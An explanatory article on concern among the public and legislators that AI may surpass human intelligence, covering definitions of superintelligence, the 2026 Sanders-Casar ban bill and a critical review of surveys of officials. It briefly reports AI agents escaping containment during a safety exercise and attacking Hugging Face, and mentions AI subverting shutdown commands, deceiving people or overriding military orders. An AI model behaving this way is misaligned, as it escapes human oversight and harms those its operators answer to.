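# Public and legislator concern that AI may surpass human intelligence, and the case it makes for ethical norms and regulation

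## What it means for AI to surpass human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people use their intelligence for, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. Since the early 1950s, some of the field's founders have expected machines to become more capable than their makers, and a few have expected the machines to end up in charge. Many legislators and citizens now worry that this will happen. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would outlaw AI more capable than humans, amid growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

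People often use the main terms in this debate interchangeably. *Narrow superhuman ability* is better-than-human performance at one kind of task, such as a pocket calculator's ability at arithmetic. *Human-level AI* does most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, though writers disagree about which tasks and which person. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, can do a wide range of intellectual work at human level. Human-level AI and AGI overlap so much that many people treat them as synonyms, but "general" refers to the range of tasks a system can do and "human-level" to how well it does them, and a system can be stronger in one respect than the other. *Superintelligence* exceeds human cognitive ability across most or all domains. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word commonly refers to a still theoretical AI that would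 surpass even AGI.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Unlike the terms for ability, it describes what people can still do about the system. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing power over its future.

### From Turing to the call for a ban

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, argued in a radio talk that machines that learn from experience would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. The talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), linked this greater ability to control: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Turing compared this to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a people has destroyed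 its machines for fear that they would evolve into its masters.

Turing gave almost no argument that machines would take control once they outstripped people. In another warning from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he did not make that claim at all. He said that even if people could keep the thinking machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". So he had already pictured machines that surpass people and still obey them.

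The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but his definition does not settle whether it would be. He favoured building such a machine, though later writers quote the passage as a warning. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

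The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that proviso the main subject of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and argued that it would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The book did much to turn a speculation among mathematicians into a public issue.

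Nine years later, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that ranks reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field. The statement doesn't mention intelligence, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use an obedient AI to design a virus could sincerely have signed it.

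The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly backs it. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of liberty to extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, organised the appeal, which drew more than 50,000 signatures according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, again lists Hinton and Bengio, now alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.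 A ban with these exit conditions makes sense only if superintelligence could be controllable, though the signatories think nobody yet knows how to make it so.

### Which humans, and at what

All these definitions compare a machine with "humans", and the comparison changes a good deal with the human one picks.

The first benchmark is the average person, which is a low bar in specialised work because the average adult cannot prove a theorem in topology or read a CT scan. The bar can be surprisingly high in everyday matters, where the same adult notices when a question makes no sense and usually admits to not knowing the answer.

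Surpassing the best expert is harder, and it means surpassing different people in different fields, since the best surgeon and the best number theorist are not the same person. A machine that equalled the leading expert in every field would have a range of expertise that no person has ever had. But a machine could be more capable overall than any human without being the best in any field, because no one person is professionally competent in law, medicine, engineering and forty languages.

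AI can also be compared with humanity as a whole, including its division of labour, libraries and institutions. Good's phrase "any man however clever" refers to individuals, so a machine could be ultraintelligent by his definition and still be far less capable than a civilisation. What people can do together also depends on how they organise themselves. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, in a single game played over the internet. But a good research laboratory regularly does things that none of its members could do alone.

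The relevant threshold for surpassing human intelligence depends on the fear. For a translator worried about her job, it is the ability to match a competent translator. If the fear is that machines will seize power, the comparison is with humanity as a whole, including its armies, its power stations and any other AI systems that remain on its side.

As of December 2026, AI has surpassed experts in a growing range of work where someone can check the result, and in parts of mathematics it has achieved results that no mathematician had. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the best models completed, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. Two months later Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of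 complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. By September 2026 the two American legislators behind a bill to ban superintelligence were citing more worrying abilities. Their release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions models that get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Sponsors of a ban have reason to pick the most alarming examples, and none of these three abilities amounts to exceeding people across most domains. It is also harder to tell whether a model has surpassed experts in work that nobody can easily check, such as a legal strategy or a plan for a company.

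### The wording of polls and of the 2026 bill

Poll questions have to be short, and they usually leave respondents to decide which humans an AI would have to surpass. In a 2025 poll quoted by a commenter on plex's (2025) forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, almost two-thirds of the Americans surveyed wanted no development of "superhuman AI" without proof first. The word "superhuman" does not specify whom the AI must outperform or at which tasks. Most respondents presumably had in mind something more capable than a calculator, but two people who gave the same answer may have been thinking of quite different machines.

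The vocabulary has since become less stable. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would start using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He said "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* remarks that he seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning. If the new usage spreads, survey respondents who say they are worried about superintelligence may have in mind ordinary AI products such as customer-service chatbots.

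A law that carries prison sentences needs a precise definition of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would outlaw any AI system that meets either part of their definition. The first part covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second covers an AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", and the sponsors add "including by overthrowing the federal government". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reads the bill's text the same way and adds that a system covered by the second part must be able both to plan the destruction or disempowerment and to carry it out.

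A short summary from the same sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold. The ban it describes covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what AGI means, so the summary, read literally, describes a ban on human-level AI under the name of superintelligence. The definition that uses "exceeds" and "most" sets a higher threshold, but how much higher is unclear because it doesn't list the domains.

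| Wording | Which humans | Which tasks | Where control comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | A separate proviso |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, "greatly" exceeded | Virtually all domains of interest | Not in the definition |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All humans, "significantly" outperformed | Essentially all cognitive tasks | A condition for lifting the ban |
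| Poll quoted under plex's post, 2025 | Unstated | Unstated | Not in the word "superhuman" |
| Sanders and Casar, short summary | Unstated; matching is enough | A broad range | Not in the definition |
| Sanders and Casar, bill as introduced | Unstated; must exceed | Most domains | Not in the definition |

The half about destroying or disempowering humanity has its own difficulties, starting with the fact that nobody can test for it directly. The sponsors seem to have recognised this, since Roll Call reports that the bill also names "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons. Whether a system qualifies also depends on current defences, so the same system might qualify while hospitals and power grids are poorly protected but not once they are secure. The sponsors' wording also treats overthrowing one government, that of the United States, as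 a case of disempowering humanity, though it falls far short of that.

### Four hard cases

A chess engine can beat every living player and would beat any team of them. If outperforming humans at one task were enough, machines surpassed us long ago, and the world took little notice. The engine rightly fails every definition in the table that requires breadth. A system that surpassed humans only at designing pathogens would also fail the bill's test of general cognition, but it might still be able to kill most people alive. The half of the bill's definition about destroying humanity is meant to cover such a system.

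It is harder to say whether a language model surpasses human intelligence when it can solve famous mathematical problems but often guesses at facts it has not learned, where a conscientious librarian would admit to not knowing. Training can produce both traits. A proof is either valid or not, so a developer can reward the model for finding a valid one. But when a factual test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing scores better, and a model trained to score well on such tests will learn to present guesses as facts.

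Whether current AI models exceed human cognition "across most domains" depends on which domains are counted and how finely they are divided. If the domains are academic subjects, perhaps the models already do, or soon will. If knowing the limits of one's knowledge counts as a domain, ordinary people still do better in at least one. Because AI abilities are so uneven, people are unlikely to agree on when AI surpassed human intelligence. Some will date it years before others, and both groups will have evidence.

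A third case is a large team of AI agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, where no single agent is superhuman. Good wrote of *a* machine, but Bostrom considered several forms of superintelligence, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* notes, including a collective form in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing one, much as a company can build an airliner that no employee could. The case is no longer hypothetical, at least in outline. When Sanders announced his bill, he cited an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A regulator who tests one agent at a time could pass every member of a team that together meets the definition.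 The bill as introduced refers to "an AI", so a court would have to decide whether a thousand copies count as one.

The last case is a system that is superhuman at everything and does exactly what its owners tell it, which is Turing's subservient machine. It plainly meets the general cognition half of the bill's test. It probably meets the other half too, because that half concerns what a system is *able* to do, whether or not it would do it without being told. The ban therefore probably covers even perfectly obedient superintelligence. Casar has a reason to want this, since he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". A machine that obeys a would-be dictator is hardly better for the people it is used against than one that obeys nobody. But misuse by an owner is a different danger, and giving the owner better control of the machine does nothing to reduce it.

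### Surpassing humans and escaping their control

The claims that AI will surpass people and that it will escape their control can each be true without the other. Turing's subservient machine would surpass people but remain under their control. Software that nobody would call intelligent has already escaped control. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a small self-copying program onto the early internet. It spread to thousands of computers faster than their operators could remove it, Morris could not stop it, and it remained out of control for a few days.

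Public fear usually treats surpassing human intelligence and escaping human control as the same thing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control". Casar, in the release that the Orlando Advocate reprints, speaks of AI "too powerful for humans to control", which implies that a powerful enough system would escape control. There may be good reasons to think so, since a system that outthinks its overseers could find ways around them that they had not imagined. But that conclusion also depends on what such a system would want and how well people could watch it. Someone can accept that superintelligence is coming and reject those further premises, as I. J. Good did when he expected such a machine but hoped it would be docile.

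Someone who tells a pollster that AI will become smarter than people has not said that they expect people to lose control of it, or that they mind. Similarly, if legislators fear loss of control, a law that defines its target by ability will forbid a superintelligence that obeys its operators but not a system of middling ability that evades them. Sanders and Casar's bill covers part of that gap in another provision, under which the proposed federal department would supervise the removal of capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands" from systems well short of superintelligence.

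## What surveys of legislators show

No survey found so far reports what legislators think about AI surpassing human intelligence. Pollsters have asked elected politicians whether governments should regulate AI, how its risks compare with its benefits, and whether they feel optimistic about it. They may also have asked members of a parliament outside the United States and Britain directly about AI surpassing human intelligence, without the result becoming widely known. Until such a result turns up, claims that legislators as a group fear superintelligence rest on answers to other questions or on public statements by a few of them.

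Surveys that come closer to measuring legislators' concern about AI surpassing human intelligence have fewer legislators among their respondents. A questionnaire sent to nearly every state legislator in the United States contains nothing about AI more capable than people. A 2026 survey that included a definition of superintelligence and a question about when it would arrive reached 111 security practitioners, only 16 or 17 of whom had ever worked in or for Congress. A survey of the Swedish public included a question about superintelligent machines that escape human control.

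### State legislatures before ChatGPT

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combine case studies of state laws with a survey of legislators. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, effectively all of them, a link to a three-to-five-minute online questionnaire. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of 1.8%. Staff could answer on behalf of the office, so some of these views may belong to aides.

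The questionnaire defines AI as computer systems that do work usually requiring human intelligence, such as blocking spam and diagnosing skin cancer. Several questions ask respondents which of the rival statements comes closest to their view. In one pair, 65% chose the statement that "the risks of waiting to regulate AI are too large" over "It is too soon to regulate AI; we don't know enough about it yet". In another, 73% chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" that innovators should take more seriously, over one calling its benefits for innovation "tremendous" and those risks fairly easy to address. Almost all respondents (96%) agreed that AI should be carefully managed, but few politicians would want to disagree with that.

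The paired statements on timing had no "don't know" option, so a legislator who had never thought about AI had to pick a side or skip the question. Each statement also combined two ideas. Someone might think that nobody knows enough about AI yet and, for that reason, want to start regulating it now.

None of the questions is about AI that equals or exceeds people. The closest are two from a set of five on particular uses, one mentioning the worry that autonomous weapons could lead to an arms race and the other mentioning unemployment from automated work. Both concern machines that do what their owners want. When the legislators chose from a list of possible laws, the most popular were one to protect data privacy (64%) and one requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products (45%). Most of the legislators probably had existing software in mind. A legislator who wanted to stop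 the police from misusing facial recognition would have chosen the same statements as one who feared human extinction.

The survey ended in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It is good evidence that state politicians were open to regulating AI before most voters had used a chatbot, but it is too old to show their current views.

### How much 65% of 129 can tell

The *margin of error* measures how far chance alone could move a sample's result away from the true figure. For a percentage from a random sample, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer, n is the number of respondents and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For the legislators who wanted to start regulating at once, p is 0.65 and n is 129:

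- p(1 − p) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275
- 0.2275 / 129 = 0.00176, and its square root is 0.042
- 1.96 × 0.042 = 0.082, or about 8 percentage points

If the 129 offices were a random sample of all state legislators' offices, the true share would probably lie between 57% and 73%, still a majority. The margin of error would be larger if some offices skipped the question. Only 91 respondents answered all 12 questions that Jacobson and colleagues used in a further analysis, and with 91 answers the margin would be about 10 percentage points.

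But the 129 offices chose to reply, and about 98% did not, so the respondents were not a random sample. The formula above does not account for *non-response bias*, the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

Suppose that only 48% of all state legislators, about 3,540 people, wanted to regulate at once, but that they were twice as likely to reply as the others (2.4% against 1.2%). They would send about 84 replies and the other 3,815 legislators about 45, so the survey would still show 65% in favor of regulating at once. A gap of little more than one percentage point between the response rates would have turned a minority into a majority. Collecting ten times as many replies in the same way would shrink the margin of error to under 3 points, but the estimate would still be centered on the wrong figure.

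The bias could also run the other way, since a legislator who fears new regulation has a reason to reply too. A low response rate also does not prove bias. Jacobson and colleagues compared their sample with all state legislators and found it close in the share of women, the balance between the two chambers and length of service. Republicans, however, made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all legislators. This hardly affects the result on social and ethical risks, because 70% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats chose the worried statement, and weighting the parties by their true shares still gives a total of 73%.

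Nobody can make the same correction for interest in AI, because there is no record of how closely the other 7,226 legislators followed it. An office is more likely to open an email about AI policy if someone there already follows the subject.

### Local officials and British MPs

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials of American counties, towns and townships, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. In spring 2022, 524 officials took part, and in May and June 2023, 504 did. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases in both parties.

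The 18-point rise is too large to be explained by chance, since the margin of error on the difference between two random samples this large is about 6 points. Comparing two waves also reduces the non-response problem. If officials who favour regulation were more likely to reply, that was presumably true in both years, so both figures would be too high but the difference would be roughly right. The comparison fails only if ChatGPT changed who replied. It may have done so to some extent, because officials who had ignored AI in 2022 were reading about it often a year later.

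The officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall impact up to the year 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive impact and 55% a negative one. The year 2100 is far enough away that some of the pessimists may have been thinking of superintelligence. But the harms that a majority of the officials expected by 2050 included more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%), worse mental health (63%) and political polarisation (59%). AI that is under human control and not especially intelligent could contribute to all of these. None of the key findings that Hatz and colleagues list is about AI surpassing people or escaping their control.

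Of the officials surveyed, 52% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. On some questions, such as AI's effect on international conflict, about a quarter answered "don't know". Such tentative opinions can change quickly, as the rise in support for regulation suggests, so the 2023 percentages are a poor guide to what the same officials would say at the end of 2026.

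YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% thought they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* adds that 27% felt more pessimistic than optimistic and 63% doubted that AI's effects would fall fairly across society. Only 6% believed that existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. The MPs' comfort with AI depended heavily on its use. 57% were happy for it to filter spam, but 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

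The poll reached a sixth of the House of Commons' 650 members. Sampling that much of a population reduces the sampling error, so statisticians multiply the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample. For the MPs this factor is 0.91, which reduces the margin on the 44% from about 9.4 points to 8.6. For the state legislators it is 0.99, which changes almost nothing. Appraise describes the MPs as representative of the make-up of the House, which is a better basis for generalizing than a survey in which fewer than 2% replied, although MPs who agree to answer polls may still differ from those who refuse.

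Neither Appraise nor Carter reports any results from the MPs about AI surpassing human intelligence. The closest topic is the speed of AI's development, which Appraise lists among the concerns covered. The statement in which the heads of AI companies ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war came out on 30 May 2023, the day before the poll closed, so most of the MPs probably answered without seeing it. The July 2024 general election then replaced more than half of the House.

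### What congressional aides expect

Recent polls in Washington have surveyed congressional aides. Their opinions are useful because they draft bills and brief the members who vote on them, but an aide's forecast may not match what the member believes.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) surveyed 85 senior aides, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans, between November 8 and 26, 2025. A quarter (with a margin of error of about 9 points) thought Congress was likely to pass a law in 2026 overriding states' AI rules, and 70% thought it unlikely. In the April 2026 edition, 11% expected a federal AI framework to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, while 48% expected the farm bill to pass and 43% expected protections for children online to pass. The two AI figures don't show a decline, because a law that overrides state rules and a federal framework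 could be quite different laws.

These questions are about what will pass, so they show little about what the aides want or fear. Aides can expect Congress to do nothing whether they think superintelligence will kill everyone or think it is science fiction. The November poll did include a question about concern, and 75% of the aides were worried that layoffs at large American companies would continue and spread. But the question didn't mention AI, so the 75% includes any who blamed tariffs or a weak economy.

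The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the House and Senate staff who answered a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules for AI. The institute reports the figure secondhand, without a sample size, and treats it as a glimpse of the views of some 12,000 aides whose average age is 27. The aides polled by Punchbowl News were more senior, and about half had worked in Congress for ten years or more. The preference for combined rules concerns who should regulate AI and doesn't show how dangerous aides think it is.

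### Policy professionals and the "existential threat"

In January 2026, Povaddo, a firm that polls policy elites, surveyed 151 people in the United States and 150 in the European Union whose daily work is to shape, influence or analyse public policy. Povaddo's May press release, *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026), reports that 41% of the Americans and 29% of the Europeans believe AI poses an existential threat to humanity. It describes the respondents as lawmakers, staffers, advocates and analysts, but doesn't say how many were lawmakers. All of them came from the firm's own panel, so they had already agreed to take surveys.

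The 12-point gap between the two continents is uncertain. With about 150 people on each side, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 11 points even if the panel members were random samples of their professions.

A "threat" can also be quite unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in two hundred might sensibly agree that AI poses an existential threat, and so might someone who puts it at one in two. It therefore matters to distinguish *concern*, meaning how worried a person is about an outcome, from the probability they give it. The phrase also doesn't specify how the disaster would happen, so people who fear only human misuse of AI could agree with it, as they could with the 2023 statement on extinction.

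Among the legislators surveyed, 92% of the Americans and 70% of the Europeans favoured stronger AI regulation. But "stronger" is relative to a country's existing rules, and the European Union already has its AI Act. Across both regions, 61% thought governments were falling short in addressing AI's negative effects. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost all the experts consulted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. Someone who expects AI to stop improving soon could still hold that view.

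### Security practitioners on superintelligence

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, went further than anyone else who has surveyed people in or near government by defining superintelligence, asking when it would arrive, and asking separately how likely people were to lose control of AI. Their 111 respondents were American security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom were current or former US government employees or officials. Of those with government experience, 17% had worked in Congress as members or staff, or in one of its support agencies. That is 16 or 17 people, too few for a useful estimate of opinion in Congress.

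The survey was a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey and was a partner in it. The think tank states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the published method suggests that they did. Still, the funder campaigns on the issue the survey measures, which is a reason to examine the details behind the headline figures.

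The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. They collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. About a third of those invited completed the survey, a far higher proportion than among the state legislators, but a high response rate doesn't correct for how the researchers chose whom to invite. They used a *convenience sample*, made up of people they could reach, so a margin of error doesn't apply. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. More than 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy.

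The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (superintelligent) systems as "significantly surpassing humans in all domains". The second definition is stricter than the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, which requires only most domains. The median respondent expected AGI-like systems in 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, while 20 respondents thought it would never happen. Several objected to the terms altogether, and one commented that AGI and superintelligence were not useful constructs for making policy.

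Unlike the earlier answers, these are about AI surpassing people. But they give only expected dates, which don't show whether respondents are concerned, since a general who expects superintelligence in 2038 may welcome it.

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, but about a quarter of respondents put the probability at 15% or lower, and another quarter put it at 75% or higher. Nearly nine in ten gave it at least a 10% chance.

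The think tank misstated this result in its own publicity. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that at the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that this would happen within ten years. That might describe the quarter who answered 75% or more, but the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen.

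It is also unclear how complete a loss of control the respondents had in mind. The press release describes a scenario with "no way to regain it", which means the loss has to be permanent. The full report refers only to AI operating outside human control, which might include an AI agent that escapes from a test and runs uncontrolled for a weekend. Some of the disagreement may come from respondents picturing different events.

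The figure that attracted most attention was that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and for the highest such probability that society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both questions. Their answers were ranges, such as "one to under five percent", and compared as follows:

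- 25 people (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit
- 9 people (16%) put it in the same range
- 22 people (39%) put it in a lower range

The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31% of all participants. The nine people in the middle group could have estimated a risk above or below their limit, since an estimate of 4% and a limit of 2% would fall in the same range. The people who clearly thought the risk was too high therefore made up just under half of those who answered both questions and less than a quarter of the whole sample. Many of the others had said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

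The 25 respondents, who have long experience of national security, think their country is running a greater risk of mass death than any benefit of AI leadership could justify. But the catastrophe they were rating need not involve a machine smarter than people. When they ranked the threats that AI poses to American security, 72% placed misuse by adversaries, for example through biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Only 39% chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which is the closest item on the list to a loss of control. Most also put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%.

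The survey closed before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so nobody knows how much the attack would have changed the answers.

### A question for legislators

In the table, the right-hand column gives the published result from each survey that comes closest to the subject of AI surpassing people.

| Survey | Respondents | When | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
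| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 US state legislative offices | December 2021 to early 2022 | Social and ethical risks are a major concern: 73% |
| Appraise | 108 British MPs | May 2023 | More pessimistic than optimistic about AI: 27% |
| Hatz and colleagues | 504 local US officials (second wave) | May to June 2023 | AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative: 55% |
| Punchbowl News | 85 senior congressional aides | November 2025 | Congress is likely to override state AI rules in 2026: 25% |
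| Povaddo | 301 policy professionals, some of them lawmakers | January 2026 | AI poses an existential threat: 41% in the US, 29% in the EU |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US security practitioners, 16 or 17 with experience in or for Congress | April to July 2026 | Superintelligence will arrive: median forecast 2038 |

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) includes a direct survey question for the Swedish public on whether AI will lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". Respondents who think it will then choose a time frame, from less than one year to more than 20 years. Pollsters could ask legislators the same question word for word.

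The question's wording has a flaw that would matter more with legislators than with the public. It combines two claims, that AI will surpass people and that it will escape their control. A legislator who considers superintelligence impossible has to answer no, and so does one who expects it within five years but trusts engineers to keep it under control. Those two would probably vote differently on a bill to ban superintelligence. Respondents also have to predict whether the disaster will happen, so a legislator who gives it a 20% chance, and thinks that chance intolerable, has to answer no as well.

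It would be better to ask separately whether AI will exceed people at most intellectual work, whether people could still control it if it did, and how much the prospect worries the respondent. The Swedish questionnaire partly does this, since another item asks whether computers or robots will be able to do all types of jobs as well as humans. A pollster would also need to measure *salience*, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, because a legislator can sincerely worry about superintelligence and still spend the session on hospitals. In 2021, Jacobson and colleagues asked how high a priority AI should be for state governments compared with issues such as healthcare, education and immigration.

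## What legislators say and sign in public

Although no pollster seems to have asked legislators what they think of superintelligence, many have discussed it in debates and hearings or signed statements about it. These legislators are named, and some refer directly to machines that escape human control. But politicians choose when to speak and what to sign, and they usually do so in front of voters, colleagues or a campaign group.

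A politician who warns of superintelligence may believe the warning. She may also be repeating what experts told her without having an opinion of her own, responding to worried voters, or signing on to a campaign because she likes part of its agenda. These motives often mix, but they lead to different behaviour later. A politician who defers to experts should change her mind when they do, and one who follows voters may drop the subject when they stop raising it. A politician most likely believes the warning if she returns to the subject for years and gives something up for it.

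### The House roundtable of April 2026

On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee met AI executives and academics for a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Dave Min's office republished, covers the remarks of four Democrats and four Republicans.

Most of them worried about what existing AI can do. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI-made pornography that uses a real person's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, objected to AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress ignored what AI was about to do to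 its members' constituents. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was mostly delighted, and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action it judged immoral. That would be a small loss of control, and it could happen even if the system were no smarter than a human general.

Only Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, raised anything like extinction. He asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The report's headline takes its "fears of 'destruction'" from this question, but the question alone doesn't show which answer he expected. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) quotes Crane calling the expansion of AI "absolute and unstoppable" at an earlier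 hearing, in June 2025. He may think that AI is dangerous and can't be stopped, or he may just have wanted to hear the panel's opinion. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he still wanted the government to pay for research on AI safety.

The roundtable is good evidence that members of both parties worry about AI. It can't show how many worry about superintelligence, because a journalist chose which remarks to report and the members who attended were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't.

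### ControlAI's statement and its signatories

In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI has persuaded more than 125 legislators to sign the same text. Its head, Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide ban can remove the danger, but the legislators who signed the text are asking for much less.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A legislator can endorse that sentence as an accurate report of the 2023 statement on extinction without sharing the fear. The text then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, so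 Labour MPs who signed were asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised. The statement doesn't mention a ban, a date or a probability.

The signature is therefore firm evidence that a legislator wants regulation and is willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction", but weaker evidence that the legislator expects AI to escape human control.

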